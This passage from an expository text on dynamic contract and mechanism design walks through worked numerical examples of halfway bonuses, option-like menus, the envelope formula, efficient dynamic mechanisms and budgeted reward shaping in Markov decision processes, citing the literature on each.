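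The principal can learn from the intermediate state what the agent did and how promising the task has become. A bonus for reaching a state is useful only insofar as the state is evidence of what the agent did. Zhang and Fang prove that if the agent has only one possible initial action, such bonuses add nothing, but terminating the task can still raise the profit.

Suppose a research project reaches a promising lead or a dead end with equal odds. At a promising lead, effort costs the researcher 1 and produces a discovery with probability 0.8 and a negative report otherwise. Without effort, the researcher makes a discovery with probability 0.5 and produces nothing otherwise. A dead end always produces a negative report. A discovery is worth 5 to the principal.

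A payment of 5 for a negative report would induce effort at a promising lead at an average cost of only 1, but the principal would also have to make that payment at every dead end. Under a standard contract, the principal does best to pay nothing and earn 1.25. If the principal can end the project at a dead end, it can offer the payment and earn 1.5.

Termination helps here only because the payment for an outcome must be the same in every state. A principal that sees both the state and the outcome could pay for negative reports only at promising leads and earn 1.5 without terminating. More generally, such a principal doesn't need termination if no outcome harms it. Paying nothing in a state gives the agent zero, just as termination does, and the principal keeps whatever the agent produces without pay. Separate payments for each combination of state and outcome therefore do at least as well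 as either of Zhang and Fang's contracts.

Their proof that a standard contract can be arbitrarily more expensive than one with a halfway bonus also illustrates this. The agent chooses between two free initial actions. The risky one leads with probability 0.9 to a state where success is free, and otherwise to certain failure. The safe one leads to the free state half the time, and otherwise to a hard state where success costs the agent 1. To induce the safe action and effort in the hard state, a standard contract must pay 5 for every success. With a bonus of 0.8 for reaching the hard state, a payment of 1 per success is enough, and the principal pays 1.4 on average. Raising the probability of 0.9 to 0.99 changes the principal's two average costs to 50 and 1.49.

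The difference in profit is much smaller, because the principal can choose not to induce the safe action. If success is worth 20, the principal pays nothing under a standard contract, the agent takes the risky action, and the principal earns 18. The bonus raises this profit only to 18.6. Paying 1 only for success in the hard state costs 0.5 on average and leaves the principal with 19.5.

| Principal's best profit | Standard contract | With halfway bonuses | With termination | Separate payments for each state and outcome |
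|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's program | 2.53 | 2.75 | 2.70 | 2.75 |
| Research project | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Risky or safe action | 18.0 | 18.6 | 18.0 | 19.5 |

The best contract can also be easier to compute when the principal sees the state. Zhang and Fang show that finding the best standard contract is APX-hard, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum. A standard contract has to motivate the agent in every state with one list of payments, much as a Markov commitment must offer the same contract to agents that arrived by different routes. If the agent has only one initial action and the payments can depend on the state, the principal can find the best payments for each state separately, using the linear programs from the one-step problem.

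### What seeing the steps is worth

Observing the state halfway through does not increase the principal's profit if each outcome can follow only one state, because the outcome then already reveals the state. At the other extreme, Zhang and Fang construct cases where this observation multiplies the principal's profit by a factor on the order of the number of initial actions times the number of final actions. These cases are a poor guide to typical gains because their costs grow exponentially from one action to the next.

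A principal that sees results along the way can also adjust later offers. Feldman, Gkatzelis and colleagues (2026) study a principal that hires workers one after another with a fixed budget in *Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing*. In one of their cases, a principal that fixes each worker's contract in advance gets at most 5/6 of the value it could get by adapting the contracts to earlier results.

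A principal may also be able to choose how much the agent learns about the state. *Complete Contracts under Incomplete Information* (Curello, Lyu and Zhang, 2024) studies how this choice depends on whether payments can vary with the state. Detailed information lets the principal match the agent's effort to each state, but an agent that knows less needs to find effort worthwhile only on average across the states.

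In any task, observing more can add at most the difference between the largest total gain and what the principal already earns from a payment at the end. For the data scientist whose methods cost 1 and 2, that difference is zero. For the student, the largest total gain is 2.9 and the standard contract earns the teacher 2.53, so observing more can add at most 0.37. The bonus for passing the presentation adds 0.22 of that.

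## When the agent learns things the principal cannot see

The principal in the running example cannot see the agent's effort, but it knows that effort costs 0.8. In many long tasks, the agent also has private information, such as its costs or skill, that changes as the work goes on. The principal may then see exactly what the agent does without knowing whether it was worth doing. It can look for evidence of a hidden action in the outcome, but it has to ask the agent about a hidden cost, and the agent will exaggerate that cost if it gains by doing so.

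Economists call the study of this problem dynamic mechanism design. A mechanism is a contract that also depends on the agent's reports. At each step the agent learns its current private information, called its type, and reports a type. The mechanism sets a decision and a payment based on all the reports so far. The principal loses nothing by considering only mechanisms under which the truth is always the agent's best report. If the agent did better by reporting a cost of 5 as 7, the principal could write a new mechanism that treats a report of 5 as the old one treated a report of 7.

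An agent can lie in a huge number of ways over many steps, but Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, point out two simplifications. The agent must report today's type before it learns tomorrow's, so it cannot coordinate its lies as freely as it could if it knew all its types from the start. And if each type depends only on the one before it, an agent that lied yesterday has the same reasons to be truthful today as one that did not. The principal then only has to make sure that the agent cannot gain from a single lie.

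### A job with an uncertain cost

Suppose having a job done tomorrow is worth 1 to the principal. The job will cost the agent θ₁ = θ₀/2 + z. The agent knows θ₀ today, when the parties sign the contract, and learns z tomorrow. The principal sees neither, but knows each is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Either party can pay the other.

If the agent did not know θ₀ at signing either, it would earn nothing from its private information. The principal would offer a price of 1 for the job, and the agent would do it whenever the cost turned out to be below 1. The agent would expect to gain 7/24, or about 0.292, from this offer, so the principal could charge a fee of that amount in advance, before the agent privately learned its cost.

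An agent that already knows θ₀ will refuse this deal if θ₀ is above about 0.47. The principal does better with a menu of fees and prices, from which the agent chooses today:

| θ₀ | Fee paid today | Price for the job tomorrow | Chance that the agent does the job | Agent's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

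To derive the menu, let V(θ₀) be the agent's expected gain and q(θ₀) the chance that it does the job. An agent whose θ₀ is lower by a small amount *d* could choose the same contract and do the job in the same cases, saving d/2 each time. To keep it from doing so, the principal must let it gain at least that much more, so V′(θ₀) = −q(θ₀)/2. An agent with θ₀ = 1 gains nothing. Adding up these differences and averaging over θ₀, the principal expects to leave the agent a rent of

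> ∫₀¹ (θ₀/2) q(θ₀) dθ₀.

Each job therefore costs the principal θ₀/2 in rent on top of the agent's cost of θ₀/2 + z. The principal wants the job done only if θ₀ + z is at most 1, so it sets a price of 1 − θ₀/2. A fee of (1 − θ₀)²/4 leaves the agent with exactly V(θ₀). An agent that chooses the contract meant for another value *r* loses (r − θ₀)²/8, so it chooses the one meant for its own value.

On average, the principal earns 1/6 (0.167) and the agent earns 0.083. If the principal waited until tomorrow and offered a single price, the best price would be 0.625, and the principal would earn only 0.141. If it knew θ₀, it would earn 0.292. But seeing z would not raise its profit above 0.167, because the agent's rent depends only on what the agent knew at signing.

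This reasoning goes back to David Baron and David Besanko, who in 1984 studied a regulator dealing over two periods with a monopolist whose costs it did not know. Pascal Courty and Hao Li applied it in 2000 to advance ticket sales, where the traveller learns the value of the trip only later. *Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2017) describes the resulting contract as an option. The traveller pays a fee for the right to buy at a set price, just as the agent above pays for the right to sell its work.

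The upfront fee violates limited liability, and an agent that cannot pay it also keeps part of the gain from later surprises. The principal must commit to the menu as well. An agent with θ₀ = 0.5 turns down the price of 0.75 if its cost turns out to be 0.9. Because the job is worth 1, both parties would then welcome a new price of 0.95. An agent that expected this offer would have less reason to pay for a high price at the start.

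### The envelope formula

Pavan and colleagues extend the equation V′(θ₀) = −q(θ₀)/2 to any number of steps. Let uₜ(xₜ, θₜ) be the agent's gain at step *t*, before payments, from decision xₜ when its type is θₜ. If truth is the agent's best report, its expected gain at signing satisfies

> V′(θ₀) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Iₜ ∂uₜ(xₜ, θₜ)/∂θₜ ],

where γ is the discount factor. The derivative on the right measures how much the type matters to the agent at step *t*. The impulse response Iₜ measures how much θₜ would change if θ₀ were slightly different and all later surprises stayed the same. In the example, I₁ is 1/2, and the derivative is −1 if the agent does the job and 0 otherwise.

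To separate the initial type from the surprises, Pavan and colleagues write each new type as a function of earlier types and an independent random shock. If F(θ₁ | θ₀) is the probability that the next type is at most θ₁, and *f* is the corresponding density, then

> I₁ = −(∂F(θ₁ | θ₀)/∂θ₀) / f(θ₁ | θ₀).

When each type depends only on the previous one, the response over several periods is the product of the one-period responses. Baron and Besanko called the two-period version a measure of informativeness, but Pavan and colleagues object to this name. If θ₁ is θ₀ plus some noise, the response is 1 however large the noise, although θ₀ predicts θ₁ poorly when the noise is large.

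The formula does not contain the payments, so the principal's decisions determine the agent's gain at every θ₀, apart from a constant that the participation constraint determines. The principal can therefore look for the decisions that maximise the total gain minus the expected rent, as in the example.

The impulse response also determines how long the principal keeps distorting its decisions to save rent. Suppose there is a job every day and the cost follows θₜ = θₜ₋₁/2 + zₜ. On day *t* the principal adds θ₀/2ᵗ to the agent's cost. After ten days this addition is less than a thousandth of θ₀, and from then on the agent does almost every job that is worth its cost. If the cost were θₜ₋₁ + zₜ instead, the addition would stay at θ₀ forever. The response can also be negative. In one of Courty and Li's cases, the traveller learns early how uncertain the trip's value is, not its average, and the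 seller may then sell more tickets than is efficient.

### Where the first-order approach fails

The formula only rules out small lies at signing. The usual method, the first-order approach, finds the best decisions subject to the formula and the participation constraint of the worst type, then checks whether the agent would gain from any other lie. In the job example, the agent would not. This tends to hold when better types always lead to more work and the impulse response does not vary erratically with the type.

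The first-order approach can fail when types rarely change. Suppose tomorrow's cost equals today's cost θ₀ with probability 0.9 and is otherwise a fresh draw between 0 and 1. The impulse response is then 1 if the cost stays the same and 0 if it changes. Under the first-order approach, the principal should have the job done after any change, but after no change only if 2θ₀ is at most 1. An agent that reported 0.6 today should therefore do the job tomorrow at a cost of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, but not at 0.6. No payments can achieve this, because a price that makes the agent work at a cost of 0.9 also makes it work at 0.6.

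Pavan and colleagues use a similar example and acknowledge that the method works only under fairly stringent conditions. Battaglini and Lamba (2019), in *Optimal dynamic contracting*, show that for all but exceptional processes, the contract found this way gives the agent a reason to lie once the parties interact often enough. Most of the solved examples in the literature satisfy an unusually strong form of monotonicity, so they make the method look more widely applicable than it is. The envelope formula still holds when the method fails, but the principal must then account for other constraints.

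### Two efficient mechanisms

A mechanism designer that wants to maximize total gain rather than profit already knows which decisions it wants and only has to find payments that make the agents truthful. Suppose two research teams share a laboratory that only one team can use, and only once. Team A would gain 0.5 from using it. Team B will find out tomorrow whether its project is worth 1 or 0, with equal odds. A gain tomorrow counts for 0.9 of a gain today. If either team uses the laboratory today, the expected gain is 0.5. Waiting is better because the laboratory can then go to B if its project is worth 1 and to A otherwise, for an expected gain of 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675.

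The dynamic pivot mechanism, which Bergemann and Välimäki introduced in 2010, charges each agent for the loss its presence causes the others. Without B, team A would use the laboratory today and gain 0.5 instead of 0.45, so B pays 0.05 today for the delay. A also pays 0.05 today, because B alone would do better not to wait. If B uses the laboratory tomorrow, it pays another 0.5 for keeping A out. A pays nothing tomorrow if B's project is worthless.

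Each team expects to gain 0.175, which is what its presence adds to the total. This amount is never negative, so no agent wants to leave at any step. An agent also does best by reporting truthfully even if it knows the other agents' current types, as long as they report truthfully. But the payments do not balance. The operator of the laboratory collects 0.325 on average here, and in other cases, such as when one party already owns what the other wants, the operator may have to add money.

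Athey and Segal (2013), in *An efficient dynamic mechanism*, balance the budget instead. They start from a team mechanism, which pays each agent the sum of the others' gains. Every agent then wants to maximize the total gain, but someone has to fund the payments. In a single step, the designer can replace actual gains with expected ones and let the agents fund each other's payments. This fails over several steps, because an agent may learn the others' types before it reports and adjust its lie. Athey and Segal pay each agent only for the change its latest report makes in the others' expected gains. If the agent reports truthfully, these changes average to zero, so the other agents cannot manipulate the expected payment.

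In the laboratory example, before B reports, A expects to gain 0.25 tomorrow. If B reports a value of 1, A's expected gain falls to 0 and B pays A 0.25. If B reports 0, A's expected gain rises to 0.5 and A pays B 0.25. The two teams make these payments only to each other. B does better by telling the truth, getting 0.75 instead of 0.25 if its project is valuable and 0.25 instead of −0.25 if it is worthless.

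The mechanism's weakness is that a team may prefer to withdraw. Team A ends up with 0.25 tomorrow whatever B reports. If A owned the laboratory and could leave at that point, it would, and it would gain 0.5 on its own. Bergemann and Välimäki explain that no mechanism can guarantee efficiency, voluntary participation and a balanced budget in every case, because Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this impossible even for a single trade between one buyer and one seller.

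### Computing the best mechanism

When the first-order approach fails, the principal can try to compute the best mechanism directly. *On the Complexity of Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Papadimitriou, Pierrakos and colleagues, 2014) studies perhaps the simplest case, in which a seller offers one buyer an item today and another later. At first, the buyer knows the value of today's item but only the probabilities of the later item's possible values. The buyer can decline the later item after learning its value.

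Selling the two items separately can earn far less than linking the sales, even if the buyer's values for them are unrelated. Suppose today's item is worth 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, and so on up to 2ⁿ. Any fixed price earns less than 2 on average, because doubling the price roughly halves the chance of a sale. The later item follows the same pattern up to a far higher limit, so its average value is N = 2ⁿ, but again no fixed price earns 2. The seller can link the sales by charging the full reported value *v* for today's item and giving away the later one with probability v/N. This chance is worth *v* to the buyer, so a higher report raises the price and the value of the chance equally, and the buyer has no reason to lie. The seller earns *n* on average, which for n = 10 is 10, compared with less than 4 from selling the items separately at fixed prices.

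If the seller may use lotteries, a linear program finds the best mechanism of this kind in polynomial time for any fixed number of buyers and periods. Without lotteries, the seller must choose one pair of prices for each type of buyer, and the problem is NP-hard. Papadimitriou and colleagues show this by building cases in which every type has a more profitable and a less profitable pair of prices, but certain types cannot both get the more profitable one because one of them would then imitate the other. Choosing the prices then amounts to finding the largest set of points in a graph with no line between any two of them, a well-known hard problem. Allowing lotteries gives the seller more options but makes the best one easier to find, as does allowing contracts to depend on the past.

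In *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design*, Zhang and Conitzer (2021) allow the principal's decisions to change the state of the world. In their example, a company sets a research group's pay and size each year based on the group's progress reports. Their linear program finds the best mechanism, with or without payments, but it has separate unknowns for every possible history. With two states and two actions, there are about a thousand five-step histories and a trillion twenty-step histories. Zhang and Conitzer prove that, for long tasks, it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 7/8 of the best achievable payoff.

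A mechanism that uses only the current report and time step can be arbitrarily worse than the best one overall, and the best mechanism of this kind is just as hard to approximate as the best one overall. Promised utility solves the problem for hidden actions, but it is not enough here because two agents that have made the same reports but are in different true states expect different gains from the same contract. The principal would therefore need a separate promise for every state the agent might be in. The problem becomes much easier if the agent cares only about the current step. The mechanism then needs to remember only the previous state and action, and computing time grows linearly with the number of steps.

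### When the past comes to light after each step

Gan and colleagues study a broader model. At each step the two parties make private observations, the agent reports what it saw, and the principal recommends an action. Both then act, and the state changes. The agent may lie about its observation, ignore the recommendation, or both.

In general, finding the principal's best policy is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This class includes all of NP. The model is this hard because it includes the case of a single decision-maker who cannot see the state. The problem remains PSPACE-hard even if the principal sees everything and only the agent cannot see the state. Gan and colleagues show this with a game in which the agent first chooses between two tasks. One is a planning problem that the agent must solve without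 seeing the state, and it earns the principal nothing. In the other, the agent guesses the result of a coin toss that the principal can see. If the principal reveals the coin with probability *x*, the agent gets an expected gain of *x* and the principal keeps 1 − *x*. The principal wants the smallest *x* that makes the agent choose the coin, and finding it requires knowing how much the agent could earn from the planning problem.

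The problem becomes tractable if both parties learn the true state, the observations and the actions at the end of each step. The agent can still lie, but the principal will find out one step later and can make the rest of the contract depend on whether the agent lied. This assumption fails in the running example, where the principal never learns whether the agent worked. It suits tasks in which an audit or a public record soon shows what happened.

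All histories that end in the same state and actions then leave the parties with the same possibilities. For each such ending, Gan and colleagues compute the set of value pairs that the principal can bring about, where a pair consists of its own expected future total and the agent's. Working backwards from the last step, they include a pair if the principal can find odds for its actions and recommendations, and a future pair for every possible event, that meet three conditions:

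- the immediate rewards and the future pairs average out to the pair in question;
- the agent cannot gain by lying, disobeying or both;
- every future pair belongs to the set already computed for the next step.

The conditions reduce to a linear program. The exact sets could have too many corners to store, so the algorithm cuts each set into thin slices along the principal's value and keeps only the points where the cuts meet the edge, along with the agent's highest and lowest values. This rounding lowers the principal's value slightly at each step but leaves the agent's values exact, so the final policy is exactly incentive compatible. For ten steps and a total error of 0.1, each set needs about 2,000 points. The principal starts from the pair that is best for itself and solves one more linear program per step to decide what to do next.

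The learning algorithm of Gan and colleagues handles unknown transition probabilities over T repetitions of the task. It first explores until it can predict the value of any policy to within δ/2, which takes on the order of K/δ² repetitions, where K depends on the size of the task. It then computes a nearly optimal policy for the estimated model and uses it for the remaining repetitions, losing at most 2δ in each. The total regret is roughly K/δ² + Tδ. Choosing δ = (K/T)^(1/3) balances the two terms and gives regret of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3). No algorithm can improve on the exponent of 2/3 in general, because earlier work proved a matching lower bound for a related problem.

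The constant K is the product of the fifth power of the number of steps, the square of the number of states, the cube of the number of joint actions and the square of the number of joint observations. With five steps, two states, two actions for each party and two possible observations that only the agent receives, K is 3.2 million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, exploring until δ falls to 0.1 would take about 320 million repetitions. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a real task may need far fewer.

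The guarantee also assumes that the agent reports truthfully and follows instructions, both while the algorithm explores and afterwards, when the policy is only approximately incentive compatible. The algorithm cannot require exact compatibility, because a tiny error in the estimated probabilities can rule out the best policy. Gan and colleagues argue that the agent does not know the probabilities either, and that its average gain from deviating shrinks to zero as T grows. But they calculate the principal's regret as if the agent never deviated, and a deviation that gains the agent a little can reduce the principal's payoff by much more.

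## Steering with a fixed bonus budget

A principal with a limited budget can face a hard problem even if it sees every action and knows exactly what the agent wants. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) studies this case. One of its examples is again a navigation app, which rewards drivers with coupons.

An action *a* in state *s* brings the agent r_A(s, a) and the principal r_P(s, a). Before the agent starts, the principal may attach a non-negative bonus b(s, a) to any combination of state and action. The agent then follows the policy that is best for it with the bonuses included, and if several are equally good it picks the one the principal prefers. The principal chooses the bonuses to

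The principal maximises the expected total of r_P under the agent's policy, subject to Σₛ,ₐ b(s, a) ≤ B, where B is the budget.

This setting assumes that unspent money is worth nothing to the principal. *The Design of Optimal Dependency and Rewards* (2025) makes the same assumption and gives two reasons for it. The agent's performance may not be comparable with money, or the principal may have no control over leftover money, as when an office must return unused funds to the government at the end of the year.

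### A bonus that changes the path

Ben-Porat and colleagues begin with a task that involves no chance. The agent goes left or right twice, so each policy amounts to a path. Three of the four paths matter:

| Path | Agent's total | Principal's total | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then right | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Left, then left | 7 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Right, then right | 6 | 5 | 2 |

Without a bonus, the agent takes the first path. A principal with a budget of 1 puts all of it on the second step of the second path. Both paths then give the agent 8, and it takes the one the principal prefers, so the principal's total rises from 2 to 3.5. The principal can't get the agent to take the path worth 5 to the principal because that would require a bonus of 2. A principal that paid bonuses from its own money, with no limit, would choose that path, since 5 − 2 = 3 is more than 3.5 − 1 = 2.5.

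The principal's payoff can jump as the budget grows. Suppose the agent has two actions, one worth 1 to the agent alone and the other worth 1 to the principal alone. A budget of 0.99 is useless, while a budget of 1 gets the principal its maximum payoff. A method that adjusts the bonuses in small steps would make no progress until the bonus for the second action reached 1.

### Shaping that keeps the best policy

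In reinforcement learning, "reward shaping" usually has almost the opposite purpose. A designer adds rewards to help a program learn faster and wants the best policy to stay the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the designer can safely add

> F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from *s* to s′. The potential Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Along a path, the potential of each intermediate state enters once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and last potentials remain. If the last is zero, the shaping changes the total of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(start).

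The driver in the first section chooses between two roads, which take 10 and 15 minutes and end 30 and 20 minutes from home. If the potential is minus the number of minutes from home, it is −35 at the start. Shaping then adds 5 to the reward for the first road and 15 to the reward for the second, so the immediate rewards change from −10 and −15 to −5 and 0. The totals still differ by 5, but the driver can now find the better road without looking ahead.

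Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward can change the best policy in some MDP. For example, a program that earns a reward for each move towards a goal, but loses nothing for moving away, may circle to collect the reward repeatedly. Potential-based shaping prevents this because, without discounting, the added rewards around a closed loop sum to zero.

According to Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without it that starts from different Q-values, so the shaping only changes where learning starts. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) likewise requires every policy that is best under the new reward to have been best under the old one. A bonus of this kind is useless to a principal whose goals differ from the agent's, because the principal needs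 the agent to change its policy. The budget limits how large that change can be.

### Money offered and money paid

Suppose a driver starts at one of three junctions with equal odds. At each junction there is a detour that would help the operator of the navigation app:

| Junction | Cost of the detour to the driver | Value to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |

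The operator must offer a bonus equal to the cost of each detour it wants. With a budget of 7, its best plan is to offer 4 at the second junction and 3 at the third, for an expected value of 11/3, or about 3.67. The first detour has the highest value per unit of cost, but paying for it would leave only 2, too little for either of the others, and the expected value would be 3.

But the driver passes only one junction, so if the operator offered all three bonuses, it would pay 4 on average and never more than 5, even though the offers add up to 12. If the limit of 7 applied to the money actually paid, the operator could get the detour at whichever junction the driver passes, for an expected value of 6.67.

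A limit on offers makes sense when placing a reward costs money, whether or not the agent collects it. In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) give the example of a network defender that sets up fake hosts to lure attackers away from real ones. The fake hosts cost the same whether or not anyone attacks them. For coupons, a limit on payments is usually more natural, and Ben-Porat and colleagues say that their methods can handle this limit too. If the task is deterministic, the principal can limit bonuses to the path the agent will take, so the two limits are equivalent.

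### The knapsack problem

The three junctions are an instance of the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses the most valuable set of items whose total weight does not exceed a given capacity. Ben-Porat and colleagues use it to prove that finding the best bonuses is NP-hard. They turn each of *n* items into a junction that the agent reaches with probability 1/n. Taking the detour there lowers the agent's reward by the item's weight and raises the principal's reward by the item's value. The budget equals the capacity.

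Any set of items that fits in the knapsack corresponds to a set of bonuses within the budget, and these bonuses earn the principal 1/n of the items' total value. Conversely, for any bonuses within the budget, the items whose junctions have a bonus large enough to induce the detour fit in the knapsack, because their total weight is no more than the total of the bonuses. The best bonuses therefore identify the best set of items, so a fast method for finding the best bonuses would solve every knapsack problem fast.

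The problem remains NP-hard when the budget limits payments instead of offers. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, had already proved this for a limit on the expected discounted payment. In their construction, the agent reaches the items one at a time and decides whether to carry each. If the driver in the example passes all three junctions in turn, the operator pays every bonus the driver accepts, and a limit of 7 again buys only the second and third detours.

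The knapsack problem is hard only when the weights and values have many digits. If the weights are whole numbers and the capacity is small, it can be solved with a table that has one entry for each possible capacity. Ben-Porat and colleagues base two approximation methods on this idea.

### STAR: random processes shaped like a tree

The first method, STAR, applies when each state has only one possible predecessor, so the states form a tree. Chance can still determine which branch the agent enters after an action.

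STAR relies on an observation about the cheapest bonuses that induce a given policy. In every state, these bonuses leave the agent exactly as well off as it would be without any. The bonus for action *a* in state *s* is therefore

> b(s, a) = Q(s, a₀) − Q(s, a),

where a₀ is the action the agent would take without bonuses, and both Q-values also leave the bonuses out. At the last choice, this bonus just repays what the agent gives up, so the state is worth as much to the agent as before. One step earlier, the agent's future prospects are then also unchanged, and the same formula applies. The agent earns no rent, so the principal can work out the price of every action in advance.

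The method divides the budget into units of size ε. Working back from the ends of the tree, it computes the most that the principal can earn from each state onward with each possible budget. For each state and budget, it goes through the possible actions and does the following:

1. It deducts the price of the action, rounded up to a whole unit.
2. It divides the remaining budget among the states that may come next in the way that earns the principal the most on average.
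3. It adds the principal's immediate reward, and keeps the action with the highest total.

A unit of 1 is fine enough for the three junctions. The first junction's entries are 0 for budgets below 5 and 9 for budgets of 5 or more. The second junction's entries rise from 0 to 6 at a budget of 4, and the third junction's entries rise from 0 to 5 at a budget of 3. At the start, STAR compares the ways to divide 7 units among the junctions and assigns them 0, 4 and 3, respectively.

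In general, rounding wastes up to one unit per state. If the tree has |S| states, a unit of αB/|S| keeps the total waste below αB. With a budget of B(1+α), STAR then earns the principal at least as much as the best bonuses with a budget of B. Its running time is on the order of

> |A| |S| k (|S|/α)³,

where |A| is the number of actions and *k* the largest number of states that can follow any one state. With 100 states and α = 0.1, the last factor is a billion. An implementation could reduce it to a million by computing the best divisions for all budgets in a single table.

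Ben-Porat and colleagues' method needs the extra money because the principal's payoff changes in jumps, so a budget that falls short by a rounding error can lose an entire detour. If the agent is willing to give up a small amount δ to benefit the principal, the method can round prices down instead, and the original budget is enough.

The price formula depends on the tree shape. If two states lead to the same later state, the principal can place a single bonus there that repays the agent for coming from either one, but the formula would count this bonus twice. Bollini and colleagues' hardness proof for hidden actions relies on similar sharing, where one contract affects several routes.

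### DFAR: processes without chance

The second method, DFAR, allows states to have several predecessors but requires that each action lead to a known next state, so each policy follows a single path. The prices of the actions along a path add up to the agent's total loss compared with its favourite path, so the principal can induce a path exactly when that loss is at most B.

The principal still has to find which of these paths is best for it. This problem is NP-hard because it is equivalent to finding the cheapest route through a network while keeping a second total, such as travel time, below a limit.

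DFAR works backward from the end of the task, listing for each state the pairs of totals that the agent and the principal can get from there onward. It deletes a pair if another is at least as good for both parties and better for one. In the path example, the list at the start includes (8, 2), (7, 3.5) and (6, 5). With a budget of 1, the agent's total must be at least 7, so DFAR picks (7, 3.5) and sets the bonuses along the path that gives these totals.

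The lists can grow exponentially if the rewards are arbitrary numbers. If all rewards are multiples of ε between 0 and 1, a list for a task of H steps has at most about H/ε pairs, and DFAR finds the exact optimum in time on the order of

> |S| |A| (H²/ε) log(|A|H/ε).

Other rewards must first be rounded to multiples of ε. DFAR then needs a budget of B + Hε, where H is the number of steps, and the principal's total is at most Hε below the best total for a budget of B. For five steps and ε = 0.01, the extra budget and the shortfall are each at most 0.05.

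Ben-Porat and colleagues tested DFAR on 10,000 randomly generated tasks, each with five steps and ten actions per state, small enough to check all 100,000 paths through a task. DFAR did better than its guarantee at every level of rounding they tried. They drew the two parties' rewards independently, so without a budget the principal got 2.5 out of a possible 5 on average. If the parties' interests were opposed, the same budget would probably achieve less, because paths that are good for the principal would tend to give the agent low rewards.

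### Policy teaching in general processes

Neither method applies when a task has both chance and shared states. Zhang and Parkes studied this general case under the name "policy teaching", as part of a broader programme they call environment design. Their examples include a teacher with a limited number of gold stars and parents who want a child to come straight home from school.

The problem is easy if the principal already knows which policy it wants. In *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (2008), Zhang and Parkes find the cheapest bonuses for a given policy with a linear program, much like the one for a least-payment contract. Their bonuses depend only on the state, so they cannot make some policies strictly best. For example, an agent might be able to stay or move in each of two states. It will stay in both only if the states are worth the same to it, and then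 it is indifferent between staying and moving. Bonuses that depend on both state and action avoid this problem.

The hard part is choosing the policy. Zhang and Parkes give each combination of state and action a variable that is 1 if the agent takes the action and 0 otherwise. Linear constraints ensure that the chosen actions are the agent's best, and add up the principal's payoff and the expected bonuses under the same policy. The result is a mixed integer program, which a solver can handle without listing all the policies (about 95 trillion for a task with 20 states and five actions), though it may take exponential time. In the school example, problems with 16 states took about 20 seconds and those with 20 states took 4 to 7 minutes. Each added state multiplies the work, even on today's computers, which are much faster than the 2008 desktop used in these tests.

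The principal may not know the agent's rewards and cannot infer them from behaviour alone, because many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A car buyer who walks away might accept a discount of 5 dollars or hold out for 5,000. In Zhang and Parkes's method, the principal guesses a reward function that fits the behaviour so far, offers the bonuses that would be best if the guess were right, and observes the response. If the agent does not react as predicted, the principal rules out every reward function that conflicts with the response, including the guess. Zhang and Parkes's best rule for choosing guesses needed fewer than seven rounds on average. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) gives conditions under which the number of rounds grows only logarithmically when the principal wants the agent to follow a particular policy.

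These guarantees assume that the agent responds to each offer without thinking about later ones. An agent that looked further ahead could refuse a sufficient bonus now to get a larger one later.

### Short-sighted agents and nudges

People often plan badly, and Yu and Ho's *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers* (2022) considers agents that look only a few steps ahead or give too much weight to the present. A person who gives too much weight to the present may prefer 11 dollars in 101 days to 10 dollars in 100 days, but 10 dollars today to 11 tomorrow. A principal that wrongly assumes a rational agent can lose almost everything it could have gained, for instance by placing its bonus at the end of a road when the driver looks only one step ahead.

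Yu and Ho compare two ways to influence such an agent. The principal can change the rewards in advance, with a limit on the total size of the changes. Finding the best changes is NP-hard, so they replace the agent's sharp choice of the best action with a smooth rule that favours better actions, and then improve the changes in small steps. The principal can instead offer the agent a bonus at the moment of decision, with a limit on the average amount paid. The bonus needed to induce each action is again the difference between two Q-values. If the principal may also randomise between actions, its problem becomes a linear program in the probabilities of reaching each state and taking each action there.

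This linear program also works for a rational agent. Each nudge only repays what the agent gives up, so expecting later nudges doesn't change how the agent values any state. Suppose the driver passes all three junctions in turn and the operator may pay 7 on average. The operator can buy the first detour for 5 and offer 3 for the third with probability 2/3, for an expected value of 12.33. Without randomising, it can get at most 11. The problem with a limit on average payments is therefore hard only when the choice in each state must be deterministic.

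Yu and Ho also tested their methods on 300 online workers, who played navigation games on a grid where they could see only nearby rewards. Changing the rewards raised the principal's payoff by 142.9 points at a cost of 73.7, and nudges raised it by 119.2 at a cost of 50.3. The short-sighted model predicted 54% of moves with changed rewards and 69% with nudges, compared with 37% and 46% for a rational model. The experiment shows that the methods can correct poor planning, but it didn't test whether they can overcome a conflict of interest, because the principal and the workers wanted the same thing in these games.

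### Ties and tight budgets

In the path example, the bonus of 1 only makes the agent indifferent. If the agent stays on its old path, the principal has spent its entire budget and still gets 2. Ben-Porat and colleagues suggest breaking such ties with a tiny extra bonus, but that takes a budget slightly above 1.

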